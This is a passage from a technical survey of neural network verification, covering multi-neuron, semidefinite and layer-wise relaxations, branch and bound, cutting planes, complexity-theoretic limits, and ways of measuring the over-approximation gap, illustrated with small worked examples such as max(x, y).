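one for each set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h joins the set.

For max(x, y), the sum x − y is smallest at x = 0, y = 1. With I = {x} and h = y, ℓ(I) is 0 and the formula gives r ≤ x. With the roles exchanged it gives r ≤ 1 − y. The second inequality is enough, because

f(x, y) = y + r ≤ y + 1 − y = 1,

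which is exact. Mao and colleagues reach the same two inequalities from a relaxation that links one ReLU's output to all the inputs of its layer. The formula also solves the pair from the previous example. It gives r₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and r₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, so r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, where the triangle gives 3.

The difficulty is that a neuron with 10 inputs can need up to 1,260 inequalities, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. But a verifier never has to list them all, because it can find the inequality most violated by a candidate solution in time proportional to the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues build two algorithms on this. OptC2V solves a linear program, adds violated inequalities and solves it again. FastC2V instead uses the new inequalities as upper lines in backward substitution, which takes much less computation but does not use the full strength of the relaxation.

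This relaxation assumes that the neuron's inputs vary independently. If an earlier step has proved a narrower range for z than the separate input ranges imply, the ordinary triangle over that narrower range may be tighter. De Palma and colleagues give an example in which leaving out the proved range makes the bound looser than the triangle program's. A verifier that keeps both sets of constraints avoids this problem.

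### Constraints on groups of neurons

Relaxing several neurons together can also improve on the triangle. k-ReLU takes a group of up to k unstable neurons in one layer and computes the smallest convex region that contains all their possible inputs and outputs.

For the pair above, the inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The joint region therefore includes the constraint r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2, which gives the third neuron's output an upper bound of 1. Both bounds are exact.

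Grouping neurons does not tighten the bound for max(x, y). The network has only one unstable neuron, because the neuron that carries y is stable and k-ReLU leaves it out. As Mao and colleagues point out, k-ReLU therefore reduces to the triangle relaxation for every k and returns 1.5. A tighter bound requires capturing the relationship between the unstable neuron and the stable one.

A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and the number of faces of the joint region grows quickly with k, so groups stay small. PRIMA, a successor to k-ReLU, computes the joint regions approximately, which lets it use many overlapping groups. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, reduce computation by using joint constraints for only a few neurons and relaxing the rest one at a time. They choose those few with the rules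 other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that r = ReLU(z) is equivalent to three conditions:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0.

The last constraint forces r to equal either 0 or z, and the first two make it the larger. The product in the last constraint makes the problem non-convex. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two variables and arranges these in a matrix. In an exact solution, this matrix is the product of a single vector with itself. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the inner products between some set of vectors. Optimising a linear quantity over such matrices is called semidefinite programming.

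Geometrically, each number in the network becomes a vector, and its value is the component of that vector along a fixed direction. The condition r(r − z) = 0 now says that the vector for r is perpendicular to the vector for r − z. This puts r on the sphere whose diameter is the vector for z, so that

r ≤ ½(z + ‖z‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector. If the length were simply |z|, the right-hand side would equal ReLU(z) and the relaxation would be exact. It loses precision because a vector can be longer than its component in one direction. For a network input with range [l, u], the relaxation limits the length by ‖x‖² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

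For the pair r₁ and r₂, adding the two bounds gives

r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + ½(‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖).

The two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram whose sides are at most 1, so their sum is at most 2√2 and the bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This is tighter than the triangle's bound of 3, which treats r₁ and r₂ as independent even though the diagonals cannot both reach their maximum length at once. The same argument applied to max(x, y) gives (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21.

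The semidefinite relaxation's advantage over the triangle relaxation can grow with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider one layer of m ReLUs with d inputs between −1 and 1, where each weight is randomly +1 or −1 and the output is the sum of the ReLUs. Each ReLU's input ranges from −d to d, so the triangle relaxation allows each ReLU to output d/2 even when every network input is zero, and its bound on the sum is at least md/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). When m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

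For a single ReLU, however, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one. If z is itself an input with range [l, u], the semidefinite upper bound on r is ½(z + √((l + u)z − lu)). This curve meets the triangle's upper line at both ends of the range and lies above it in between, unless l = −u, when the two coincide. With the range [−1, 3] and z = 0, the semidefinite bound is about 0.87 and the triangle bound is 0.75.

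Adding linear constraints to the semidefinite program can give a verifier both advantages. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues do this in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, and Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) add such constraints step by step in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) give an exact convex formulation in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*. It requires the matrix to be a sum of products of vectors without negative entries, and testing that condition is as hard as verification. As a compromise, *(DNN)²* (2026) solves the relaxation that requires only a positive semidefinite matrix without negative entries.

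Semidefinite programs are slow to solve. Raghunathan and colleagues' programs took about 25 minutes per image, five times as long as the linear programs. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the computation existing solvers need grows roughly with the cube of the problem size, and that these solvers remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, whereas bound propagation handles millions.

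SDP-CROWN aims to get some of the tightness of the semidefinite relaxation with less computation, mainly for ℓ2 regions. Standard linear bounds enclose a layer's possible inputs in a box, and the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds that need to hold only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid, and then substitutes backwards as usual. Its ellipsoids must line up with the coordinate axes, although a layer's weighted sums usually tilt them. The newer method by Chiu and colleagues keeps the tilted shape.

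### Branch and bound

Each of these methods returns "unknown" on some true properties, but branch and bound makes them complete. To prove that the margin stays above zero, it keeps a list of subproblems, starting with only the original problem, and repeats the following steps.

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the subproblem is finished.
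2. Otherwise, find the input at which the relaxed network reaches this bound, and run the real network on it. If the real margin is zero or negative, answer "violated".
3. If the real network behaves correctly there, choose an unstable neuron and split the subproblem in two, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Add both to the list.

When the list is empty, the property holds. Li and colleagues point out that step 2 takes almost no computation after backward substitution. The bound is then a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum over a box is at the corner where inputs with positive coefficients take their lowest values and inputs with negative coefficients take their highest.

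The procedure is complete because a network has finitely many neurons, and once the splits have fixed all of them, a linear program gives the exact answer. Backward substitution alone is not enough. For example, if z is between −1 and 1, then in the case z ≥ 0 the function |z| = 2·ReLU(z) − z simplifies to z, whose minimum over the original box is −1. The verifier also has to use the constraint z ≥ 0. β-CROWN does so with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. Wherever z ≥ 0, z is at least z − βz, and choosing β = 1 gives the correct bound of 0.

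The choice of which neuron to split greatly affects the number of subproblems. Li and colleagues compare two neurons that matter equally for the output, A with range [−2, 18] and B with range [−4, 4]. A rule based on width would split A. But suppose the proof is blocked because the relaxed network fails at an input where A receives 8 and B receives 0. There, A's upper line allows an output of 9 instead of 8, while B's allows 2 instead of 0, so splitting B removes twice as much error at that input.

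A tighter relaxation can also reduce the number of splits. For verifiers that stop only when a bound is guaranteed to be exact, Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest relaxation that treats each layer as a whole never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation. In one of their examples, it needs exponentially fewer subproblems than DeepPoly and exponentially less running time. The proof for all networks covers only the number of subproblems, not the running time, and each bound from the stronger relaxation takes much longer to compute. In practice, splitting many times with a fast bound often works better than splitting a few times with a slow one.

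### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

The other common route to completeness is to describe the network exactly and leave the search to a general solver. Each unstable ReLU gets a switch s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ us, r ≤ z − l(1 − s), s ∈ {0, 1}.

With s = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ z, so r = z. With s = 0, the third becomes r ≤ 0, so r = 0. This is a mixed-integer program because only some of the variables have to be whole numbers.

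The solver begins by letting each s take any value between 0 and 1. The third inequality then requires s ≥ r/u, and the fourth requires s ≤ (z − l − r)/(−l). A suitable s exists only if r/u ≤ (z − l − r)/(−l), which simplifies to r ≤ λ(z − l), the upper edge of the triangle. A mixed-integer solver thus starts from the triangle program, and branching on a switch splits a neuron. This is a form of branch and bound that uses little information specific to neural networks. Salman and colleagues report that it runs quickly on networks trained with a relaxation in mind and much more slowly on ordinary ones.

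These solvers also use cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude part of the relaxed region without excluding any valid solution. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can serve as cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to bound propagation. These cuts can involve the switches and neurons from any layer, and can come from a mixed-integer solver.

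BICCOS, from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neuron 1 is active (s₁ = 1) and neuron 2 is inactive (s₂ = 0). No counterexample can fall in this case, so the verifier can add the cut s₁ ≤ s₂ to all the other subproblems. The cut excludes real inputs, but only ones for which the verifier has already proved the property.

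### Which orderings are theorems

The table compares the methods on the two small examples. The amounts of computation are rough estimates, and for the first five methods they are for a single bound.

| Method | max(x, y) | r₁ + r₂ | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 4 | one forward pass with two numbers per neuron |
| Zonotope, or linear bounds with fixed α | 1.5 | 3 | one pass through the network |
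| Linear bounds with optimised α | 1.5 | 3 | tens of backward passes |
| Triangle | 1.5 | 3 | one linear program |
| Semidefinite, without extra linear constraints | 1.21 | 2.41 | roughly cubic in problem size |
| k-ReLU | 1.5 | 2 | a linear program, plus up to 2ᵏ cases per group |
| All inputs of each neuron | 1 | 2 | repeated linear programs |
| Branch and bound, mixed-integer programming | 1 | 2 | exponential in the number of unstable neurons at worst |

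Most of the provable orderings hold because, with the same ranges, adding a constraint can never loosen a bound. The triangle is therefore at least as tight as intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds with any α. The relaxation that uses all of a neuron's inputs is at least as tight as the triangle, and so is k-ReLU if it keeps the triangle's constraints. A semidefinite program with the triangle's constraints added is at least as tight as both the triangle and the original semidefinite program.

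Linear bounds with lower slope α = 0 are never looser than intervals, even when each method computes its own ranges, because the region 0 ≤ r ≤ λ(z − l) fits inside the box. Baader and colleagues therefore call this version strictly more precise than intervals. Linear bounds with the best possible α are at least as tight as a zonotope, because α = λ is one of the options. This second theorem doesn't fully apply to α-CROWN in practice, because gradient steps may not find the best α.

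For other pairs, neither method is always tighter. Each row below gives one problem on which the first method is tighter and one on which the second is.

| Pair | First is tighter | Second is tighter |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals and linear bounds with the smaller-area rule | minimum of ReLU(z) on [−1, 3]: 0 against −1 | maximum of max(x, y): 2 against 1.5 |
| Zonotope and linear bounds with α = 0 | minimum of ReLU(z) − ½z on [−1, 1]: 0 against −0.5 | minimum of ReLU(z) on [−1, 1]: −0.5 against 0 |
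| Triangle and semidefinite without extra constraints | maximum of ReLU(z) − ¾z on [−1, 3]: 0.75 against 0.875 | maximum of max(x, y): 1.5 against 1.21 |
| k-ReLU and all inputs of each neuron | maximum of ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) on [−1, 1]: 0.5 against 0.75 | maximum of max(x, y): 1.5 against 1 |

The usual ranking of these pairs is therefore only a tendency. Salman and colleagues say only that CROWN and DeepPoly "can achieve better verification results" than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. *SDP-CROWN* likewise calls semidefinite relaxations "typically tighter" than most other convex ones. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes intervals as the fastest and least precise form of bound propagation. That is generally true in practice, but the first row of the table is an exception. A verifier can avoid such exceptions with little extra work by computing both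 bounds and keeping the tighter one, which is sound because both are valid.

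## What theorems say about the limits of relaxation

A verifier that computes several bounds and keeps the tightest can do no better than the best relaxation it uses. Researchers have proved that none of a series of increasingly tight relaxations, from intervals and the triangle to relaxations that constrain a whole layer or many layers at once, gives exact bounds on every network. Some of the theorems cover every network that computes a given function, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by computing the same function with a different network.

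### Intervals fail on three points

In a simple classification problem on a line, the point 0 belongs to a positive class, and −2 and 2 belong to a negative class. A network with one input and one output classifies a point by the sign of its output. Points of different classes are 2 apart, so a network could be robust at all three points for every radius ε below 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that interval bound propagation cannot verify this robustness for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

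Networks that are robust in this sense are easy to build. One of them computes

f(x) = 1 − |x| = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On the region from −ε to ε, however, intervals only establish that each ReLU lies between 0 and ε. They give a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε, so they prove robustness at 0 only for ε below ½.

The proof for all networks is by contradiction. If intervals could prove robustness at all three points for every radius below 1, the output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would equal 0 at both −1 and 1. By the main lemma, if a ReLU network gives the same output at several inputs, some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has interval bounds that include that output. Here, the bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 must include 0,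 so intervals fail to prove robustness for some radius below 1. For f(x) = 1 − |x|, the interval from −½ to ½ is an example.

Every network thus fails at some radius below 1, but for any given radius below 1 there is a network that succeeds. For example, with

f(x) = 1 − 5·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 5·ReLU(−x − 0.8),

intervals prove robustness at 0 for every radius below 0.9, and at −2 and 2 for every radius below 1. The theorem only matters when the regions around differently labelled points almost touch. Mirman and colleagues offer it as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of image classifiers. But image benchmarks usually use radii far below half the distance between images of different classes, so the explanation is doubtful.

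Their theorem for networks with one hidden layer applies even when the regions do not touch. It uses the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and requires the network to output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot prove that such a network is robust at that radius if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. This holds even though some of these networks are robust.

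The reason is that a ReLU, once active, stays active for all points further in the same direction. To make its output rise and fall repeatedly, the network has to cancel old slopes with new ones. The slopes cancel in the function, but their absolute values add up in the interval's width. After enough changes of direction, the interval around the first or last point is wide enough to include 0.

A second hidden layer can stop this growth. Baader and colleagues build a step by nesting one ReLU inside another, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Interval bounds on this step are exact because the outer ReLU caps the output at 1.

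### Why the dual does not beat the triangle

The triangle relaxation gives the exact lower bound for 1 − |x|. For x between −ε and ε, the upper lines for the two ReLUs are ½(x + ε) and ½(−x + ε). These add up to ε, so the bound is 1 − ε.

The dual problem seemed to offer a way around the limit that the triangle sets for methods that relax each ReLU separately. In the dual, a verifier removes the constraints that describe the network and adds each constraint's violation, times a multiplier, to the quantity it minimises. These can be the relaxed constraints or the original ones, which contain the exact ReLU. The original constraints look more promising because they don't involve the triangle.

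Salman and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem and its dual give the same best bound, assuming that the functions bounding each activation have limited slope over the neuron's range. Their second theorem shows that the dual of the original problem gives this bound too, if the relaxation is the tightest possible for each activation. This theorem assumes that the activations in a layer act independently of one another, which holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over separate windows.

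The equality holds because, once the multipliers are fixed, the dual splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to minimise a linear function of the input z and the output r over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function on this graph always reaches its minimum at one of (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). These are the corners of the triangle, so minimising over the whole triangle gives the same value.

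This limit is often called the single-neuron barrier. It does not apply to semidefinite relaxations, to relaxations that use several neurons or inputs jointly, or to branch and bound. It also does not determine how loose the best bound is on a trained network. Salman and colleagues measured that looseness in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years.

### Redesigning the network

The single-neuron barrier applies to a given network, and a different network that computes the same function might have a tighter bound. For example, when max(x, y) is computed as y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

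For functions of one input, redesigning the network often makes exact bounds possible. The table shows which kinds of piecewise linear functions can always be expressed by a ReLU network with exact bounds on every interval. "Open" marks cases that Baader and colleagues did not settle.

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
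| Linear bounds with lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| All neurons in a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes |

Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box, even though the function's true maximum over a box is easy to find. It is the value at the corner where both inputs are largest.

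1. A finite network divides its input space into finitely many regions, on each of which it is linear. Somewhere on the line x = y there is therefore a point with a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU is always active, always inactive, or switches exactly at x = y.
2. Within this neighbourhood, the stable ReLUs are linear and can be merged into the weighted sums. The remaining ReLUs all switch at x = y.
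3. A sum of ReLUs that all switch at the same place equals a linear term plus a single ReLU(x − y), and so does a ReLU applied to such a sum. Replacing them layer by layer reduces the network to one ReLU. Each replacement leaves the triangle bounds as tight as before or makes them tighter.
4. The only network of this form that computes max(x, y) is y + ReLU(x − y), whose bounds are not exact. The original network's bounds are no tighter, so they are not exact either.

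On a square of side s around a point with x = y, the reduced network has a gap of s/2, and the original network's gap is at least as large. But the argument only applies to squares inside the neighbourhood from step 1, which can be tiny for a large network, so the theorem does not give a minimum gap that holds for all networks.

It also depends on requiring exact bounds on every box. A network can compute max(x, y) on the unit square as

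1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)).

Even intervals give the exact upper bound of 1 there, because the outer ReLU is never negative. But on the smaller square from 0 to ½, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.75 instead of ½. The developer has made the bound exact on one region by building that region's answer into the network.

Baader and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem that, for every continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range. However, Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into this form is NP-hard.

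### Relaxing a whole layer jointly

A relaxation that uses all of a layer's inputs gives exact bounds for y + ReLU(x − y). Mao and colleagues proved that relaxations of this kind are inexact for some networks, even with unlimited computing power. They proved this for the tightest possible relaxation of a single layer, which is the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and outputs the layer can produce. This relaxation takes too much computation for large networks, but no practical method that relaxes one layer at a time is tighter.

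In their example, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

If both ReLUs are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is active, its output can be as large as 2, and the other is 0. The possible values of (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus the line segments from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

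The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the triangle this equals 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1. On each segment, one of the two terms is exactly 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

The relaxation gives 0. The network reaches (2, 0) from the input (−1, −1) and (0, 2) from (−1, 1). A convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which no input produces. At (1, 1), the rest of the network would output 0. The constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they relate only neighbouring layers and must allow every value that the earlier constraints allow.

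Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 increases the gap from 1 to 1,000, so the error has no upper limit. Scaling alone is a weak argument because it also enlarges the network's true outputs, so Mao and colleagues prove a separate result about relative error. For any factor, they construct a network whose proven output range is wider than the true range by at least that factor.

### Relaxing several layers jointly

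A relaxation that covers all the example's layers together would give the exact minimum. Mao and colleagues show that covering only part of a network is not enough in general. They prove this by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged.

Suppose a relaxation can cover half the layers at a time. If we count weighted sums and ReLUs as separate layers, the example has 5 layers. Adding 7 layers that pass on u₁ and u₂ unchanged brings the total to 12, so the relaxation can cover 6 at a time. No 6 consecutive layers now reach from the layers that compute u₁ and u₂ to the layers that use them. The relaxation therefore still allows (1, 1), and its bound is still 0.

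The same construction works when the share of layers is fixed at any value below 100%, and so also for any fixed number of layers. A relaxation of the whole network at once would be exact, but computing it would amount to solving the original problem. GCP-CROWN, whose cuts can involve neurons from any layer, is a looser version of this complete relaxation.

Mao and colleagues extend the result on unbounded absolute error to sigmoid, tanh and several other activations. They also formalise all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

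### Adding neurons or splitting the region

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make the layer-wise relaxation exact. One is to add neurons that clip the output to its true range. In the example, the output y lies between 1 and 2, so the developer can append

1 + ReLU(y − 1) − ReLU(y − 2),

which leaves every real output unchanged. The difference between these two ReLUs is always between 0 and 1. A relaxation that treats them jointly includes this as a linear constraint and gives the exact bounds 1 and 2. The construction is not practical, because the developer has to know the true range first.

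On a fixed region, clipping also works for single-neuron relaxations, although Mao and colleagues present this as something such relaxations cannot do. If the developer writes the clipping step as 2 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y − 1)), even intervals give bounds of 1 and 2. Joint relaxations have a real advantage when the bounds must be exact on every box. For max(x, y), the best layer-wise relaxation gives exact bounds with the ordinary network y + ReLU(x − y), but the triangle relaxation cannot do so with any network.

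The other remedy is to partition the input region, as branch and bound does. The layer-wise relaxation is exact if every part of the region remains a convex shape after each layer. In the example, three parts are enough to prove the minimum of 1:

- where the first ReLU is inactive, u₁ is 0 and the term |u₁ − 1| alone contributes 1;
- where the second ReLU is inactive, the same holds for u₂;
- where both are active, the output is 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1.

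Joint relaxations can need far fewer parts than single-neuron ones. One example is a network that computes the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing two at a time. The joint layer-wise relaxation is exact for this network without any partition, and its number of constraints grows only in proportion to d. With a single-neuron relaxation, splitting the first comparison leaves two problems, each of which is a maximum of d − 1 numbers and again has inexact bounds. The splitting continues until there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ parts, which is 512 for 10 numbers and more than 500,000 for 20.

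### Limits that apply to every fast verifier

Results from complexity theory apply to any polynomial-time verifier, whatever type of relaxation it uses (including semidefinite), as long as P ≠ NP or a similar assumption holds.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves such a limit for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. It turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network of this kind whose output is never negative. For any constant η above 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose minimum output is 0 from those whose minimum output is at least (⅛ − η)m.

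A fast, sound verifier that always proved the minimum positive in the latter case would solve this problem. So unless P = NP, every fast, sound verifier gives a lower bound of 0 or less on some network whose true minimum is at least (⅛ − η)m. The gap between the bound and the true minimum can therefore grow with the size of the problem for every such verifier, as it does for layer-wise relaxations.

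Certified radii have a similar limit. Let r₀ be the size of the smallest input change that makes a network fail, and r the radius that a verifier proves safe. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a ratio r₀/r below roughly ln n for a network with n neurons. Here, the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. The theorem describes how the ratio grows with n and does not give a figure for a particular network size.

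Some verifiers instead bound the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. A bound on this constant gives a radius around the input within which the output cannot reach the decision threshold. The constant is even harder to approximate. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of about d¹⁻ᶜ, where d is the number of inputs and c is any positive constant. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, under which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n.

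Having few inputs helps only so much. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, a verifier can list and check every linear region in time on the order of nʰᵈ. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the shape of the ACAS Xu networks, this is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Froese and colleagues prove under the same hypothesis that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent in any algorithm's worst-case running time has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

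### What this leaves open about trained networks

All of these proofs use specially constructed networks, such as ones that encode a 3-SAT formula, rather than trained ones. The hard cases might therefore depend on exact relationships among the weights that would not occur in practice. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) tests this idea mathematically by adding a small random error to every weight and bias.

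The noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1. If randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time, then no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average over the noise for every original network. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons have at most three inputs each.

The proof again starts from 3-SAT. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most 90% can be. Soltanalian builds a network whose maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. With m clauses, the maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. A threshold halfway between these two values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m,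 but noise this small exceeds the margin and changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the smallest number in the proof, that is about 0.03%.

Random noise alone therefore does not make verification easy, but training does much more than add noise. Soltanalian points out that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on real data. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks that have a special architecture, an output that is monotone in the inputs, or large margins produced by training. A large margin helps because even a loose bound can then be above zero.

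The number of unstable neurons matters too. A network with 20 unstable neurons in the region has at most about a million cases to check, however many other neurons it has. None of the theorems limits how far training can reduce the number of unstable neurons, or how much accuracy a network loses as a result.

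## How the over-approximation gap is measured

The theorems do not give the size of the gap on a trained network, so researchers must measure it. The true worst case is usually unknown, so every measurement needs a reference value in its place, and the choice of reference can change the result considerably.

### Choosing a reference

An exact solver gives the true worst case, but it finishes only on small networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses one to check α-CROWN on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The true range of one output is −17.26 to −15.49, and α-CROWN's range is −17.77 to −15.2. Its lower bound is 0.51 too low and its upper bound is 0.29 too high.

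For larger networks, the usual reference is a PGD attack. Every input the attack tries gives a real output, so the attack bounds the true worst case from the other side. For an upper bound on a maximum,

attack's best output ≤ true maximum ≤ proven bound.

The difference between the proven bound and the best value an attack finds is at least as large as the true gap, and a weak attack makes it larger. For example, max(x, y) has a maximum of 1 on the unit square, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, so the true gap is 0.5. If an attack finds a value of only 0.8, the measured gap is 0.7, which makes the verifier look looser than it is.

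A solver that runs out of time causes the same problem, because it leaves a range instead of an exact answer. Salman and colleagues limited their exact solver to one hour. For one small network with ordinary training, the solver could establish only that between 53.4% and 94.0% of test inputs are misclassified or vulnerable. The triangle relaxation could prove only that this share is at most 98.0%. The relaxation therefore overestimates the share by between 4 and 45 percentage points, and comparing it with the lower figure alone would give 45.

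If the reference is a stronger relaxation, the measured gap is too small because the reference is itself loose. On max(x, y), the interval bound is 0.5 above the triangle relaxation's bound but 1 above the true maximum. De Palma and colleagues report their bounds as differences from those that Gurobi, a commercial solver, computes for a standard relaxation. Several of their methods are tighter than this reference. Such differences rank methods reliably, but they don't show how far any method is from the true worst case.

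### Output bounds and ranges

The most direct measure is the difference B − R between the proven bound B and the reference R, but it depends on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 makes the gap 10 times as large without changing any classification.

In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022), Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues prefer to compare verification methods by their bounds rather than by how many properties they prove. They argue that most benchmarks use a much smaller ε than attackers do, which makes the branch-and-bound search artificially short. They plot the distribution of each method's bounds over all test inputs, so readers can see whether a better average comes from a few inputs or from most of them.

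A ratio of widths doesn't depend on the scale. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, use

(total width of the proven output ranges) / (total width of the true output ranges).

For max(x, y) on the unit square, the true range is [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives [0, 1.5], so the ratio of the computed width to the true width is 1.5. Interval bounds give [0, 2], a ratio of 2. Fingerhut and colleagues estimate the true ranges from random samples, which usually miss the extremes, so the reported ratio is an upper limit on the real one. For example, ten random points in the unit square cover about 68% of the range of max(x, y) on average, which would raise the triangle relaxation's ratio from 1.5 to about 2.2.

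Fingerhut and colleagues show how much the measured gap depends on the reference. Their networks compute the difference of two increasing functions, which makes output ranges quick to bound. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x between 0 and 2 has a true range of width 1. One way of writing it as such a difference gives the range [−2, 2], and another gives [−1, 1]. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the computed width can never be less than the sum of the function's rises and falls, which is 2 here. The second range is therefore the tightest this architecture allows, although it is twice as wide as the true one. The paper's main result, ranges within 0.5% of the lower bound, is measured against the architecture's limit rather than the true range.

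*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) measures the distance from the proven output box to the smallest box that contains all true outputs. Both this distance and the width ratio ignore how the outputs depend on each other. Suppose the correct class scores between 1 and 3, and the other class always scores exactly 0.5 less. The true margin is always 0.5, and the smallest box is [1, 3] × [0.5, 2.5]. A verifier that finds this box has a width ratio of 1, but from the box alone it can only prove a margin of at least 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.

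The volume of the output set is even harder to interpret. If every output's range is 10% too wide, the volume is 2.6 times too large with 10 outputs and almost 14,000 times too large with 100.

### Certified and attacked radius

One measure of the gap is the ratio of the certified radius to the attacked radius. The certified radius is the largest ε at which the verifier proves the property around a given input, and the attacked radius is the smallest ε at which an attack finds a violation. A ratio of 1 means there is no gap. Rescaling the output doesn't change the ratio.

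For max(x, y), suppose each input can differ from the centre (0.5, 0.5) by up to r, and the property is that the output stays below 1.1. In this example, the inputs may leave the unit square.

| | Upper bound at radius r | Radius | Share of true radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0.5 + r | 0.6 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0.5 + 2r | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| Intervals | 0.5 + 3r | 0.2 | 1/3 |

If the attack first succeeds at 0.75, the triangle's ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

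The ratio also depends on the input. With the same network and relaxation as before, but around (0.7, 0.3), x − y stays positive and the triangle relaxation's bound is exact up to a radius of 0.2. For the property "output below 0.85", the certified and true radii are both 0.15, so the ratio is 1. For "output below 1.1", they are 0.3 and 0.4, so the ratio is 0.75.

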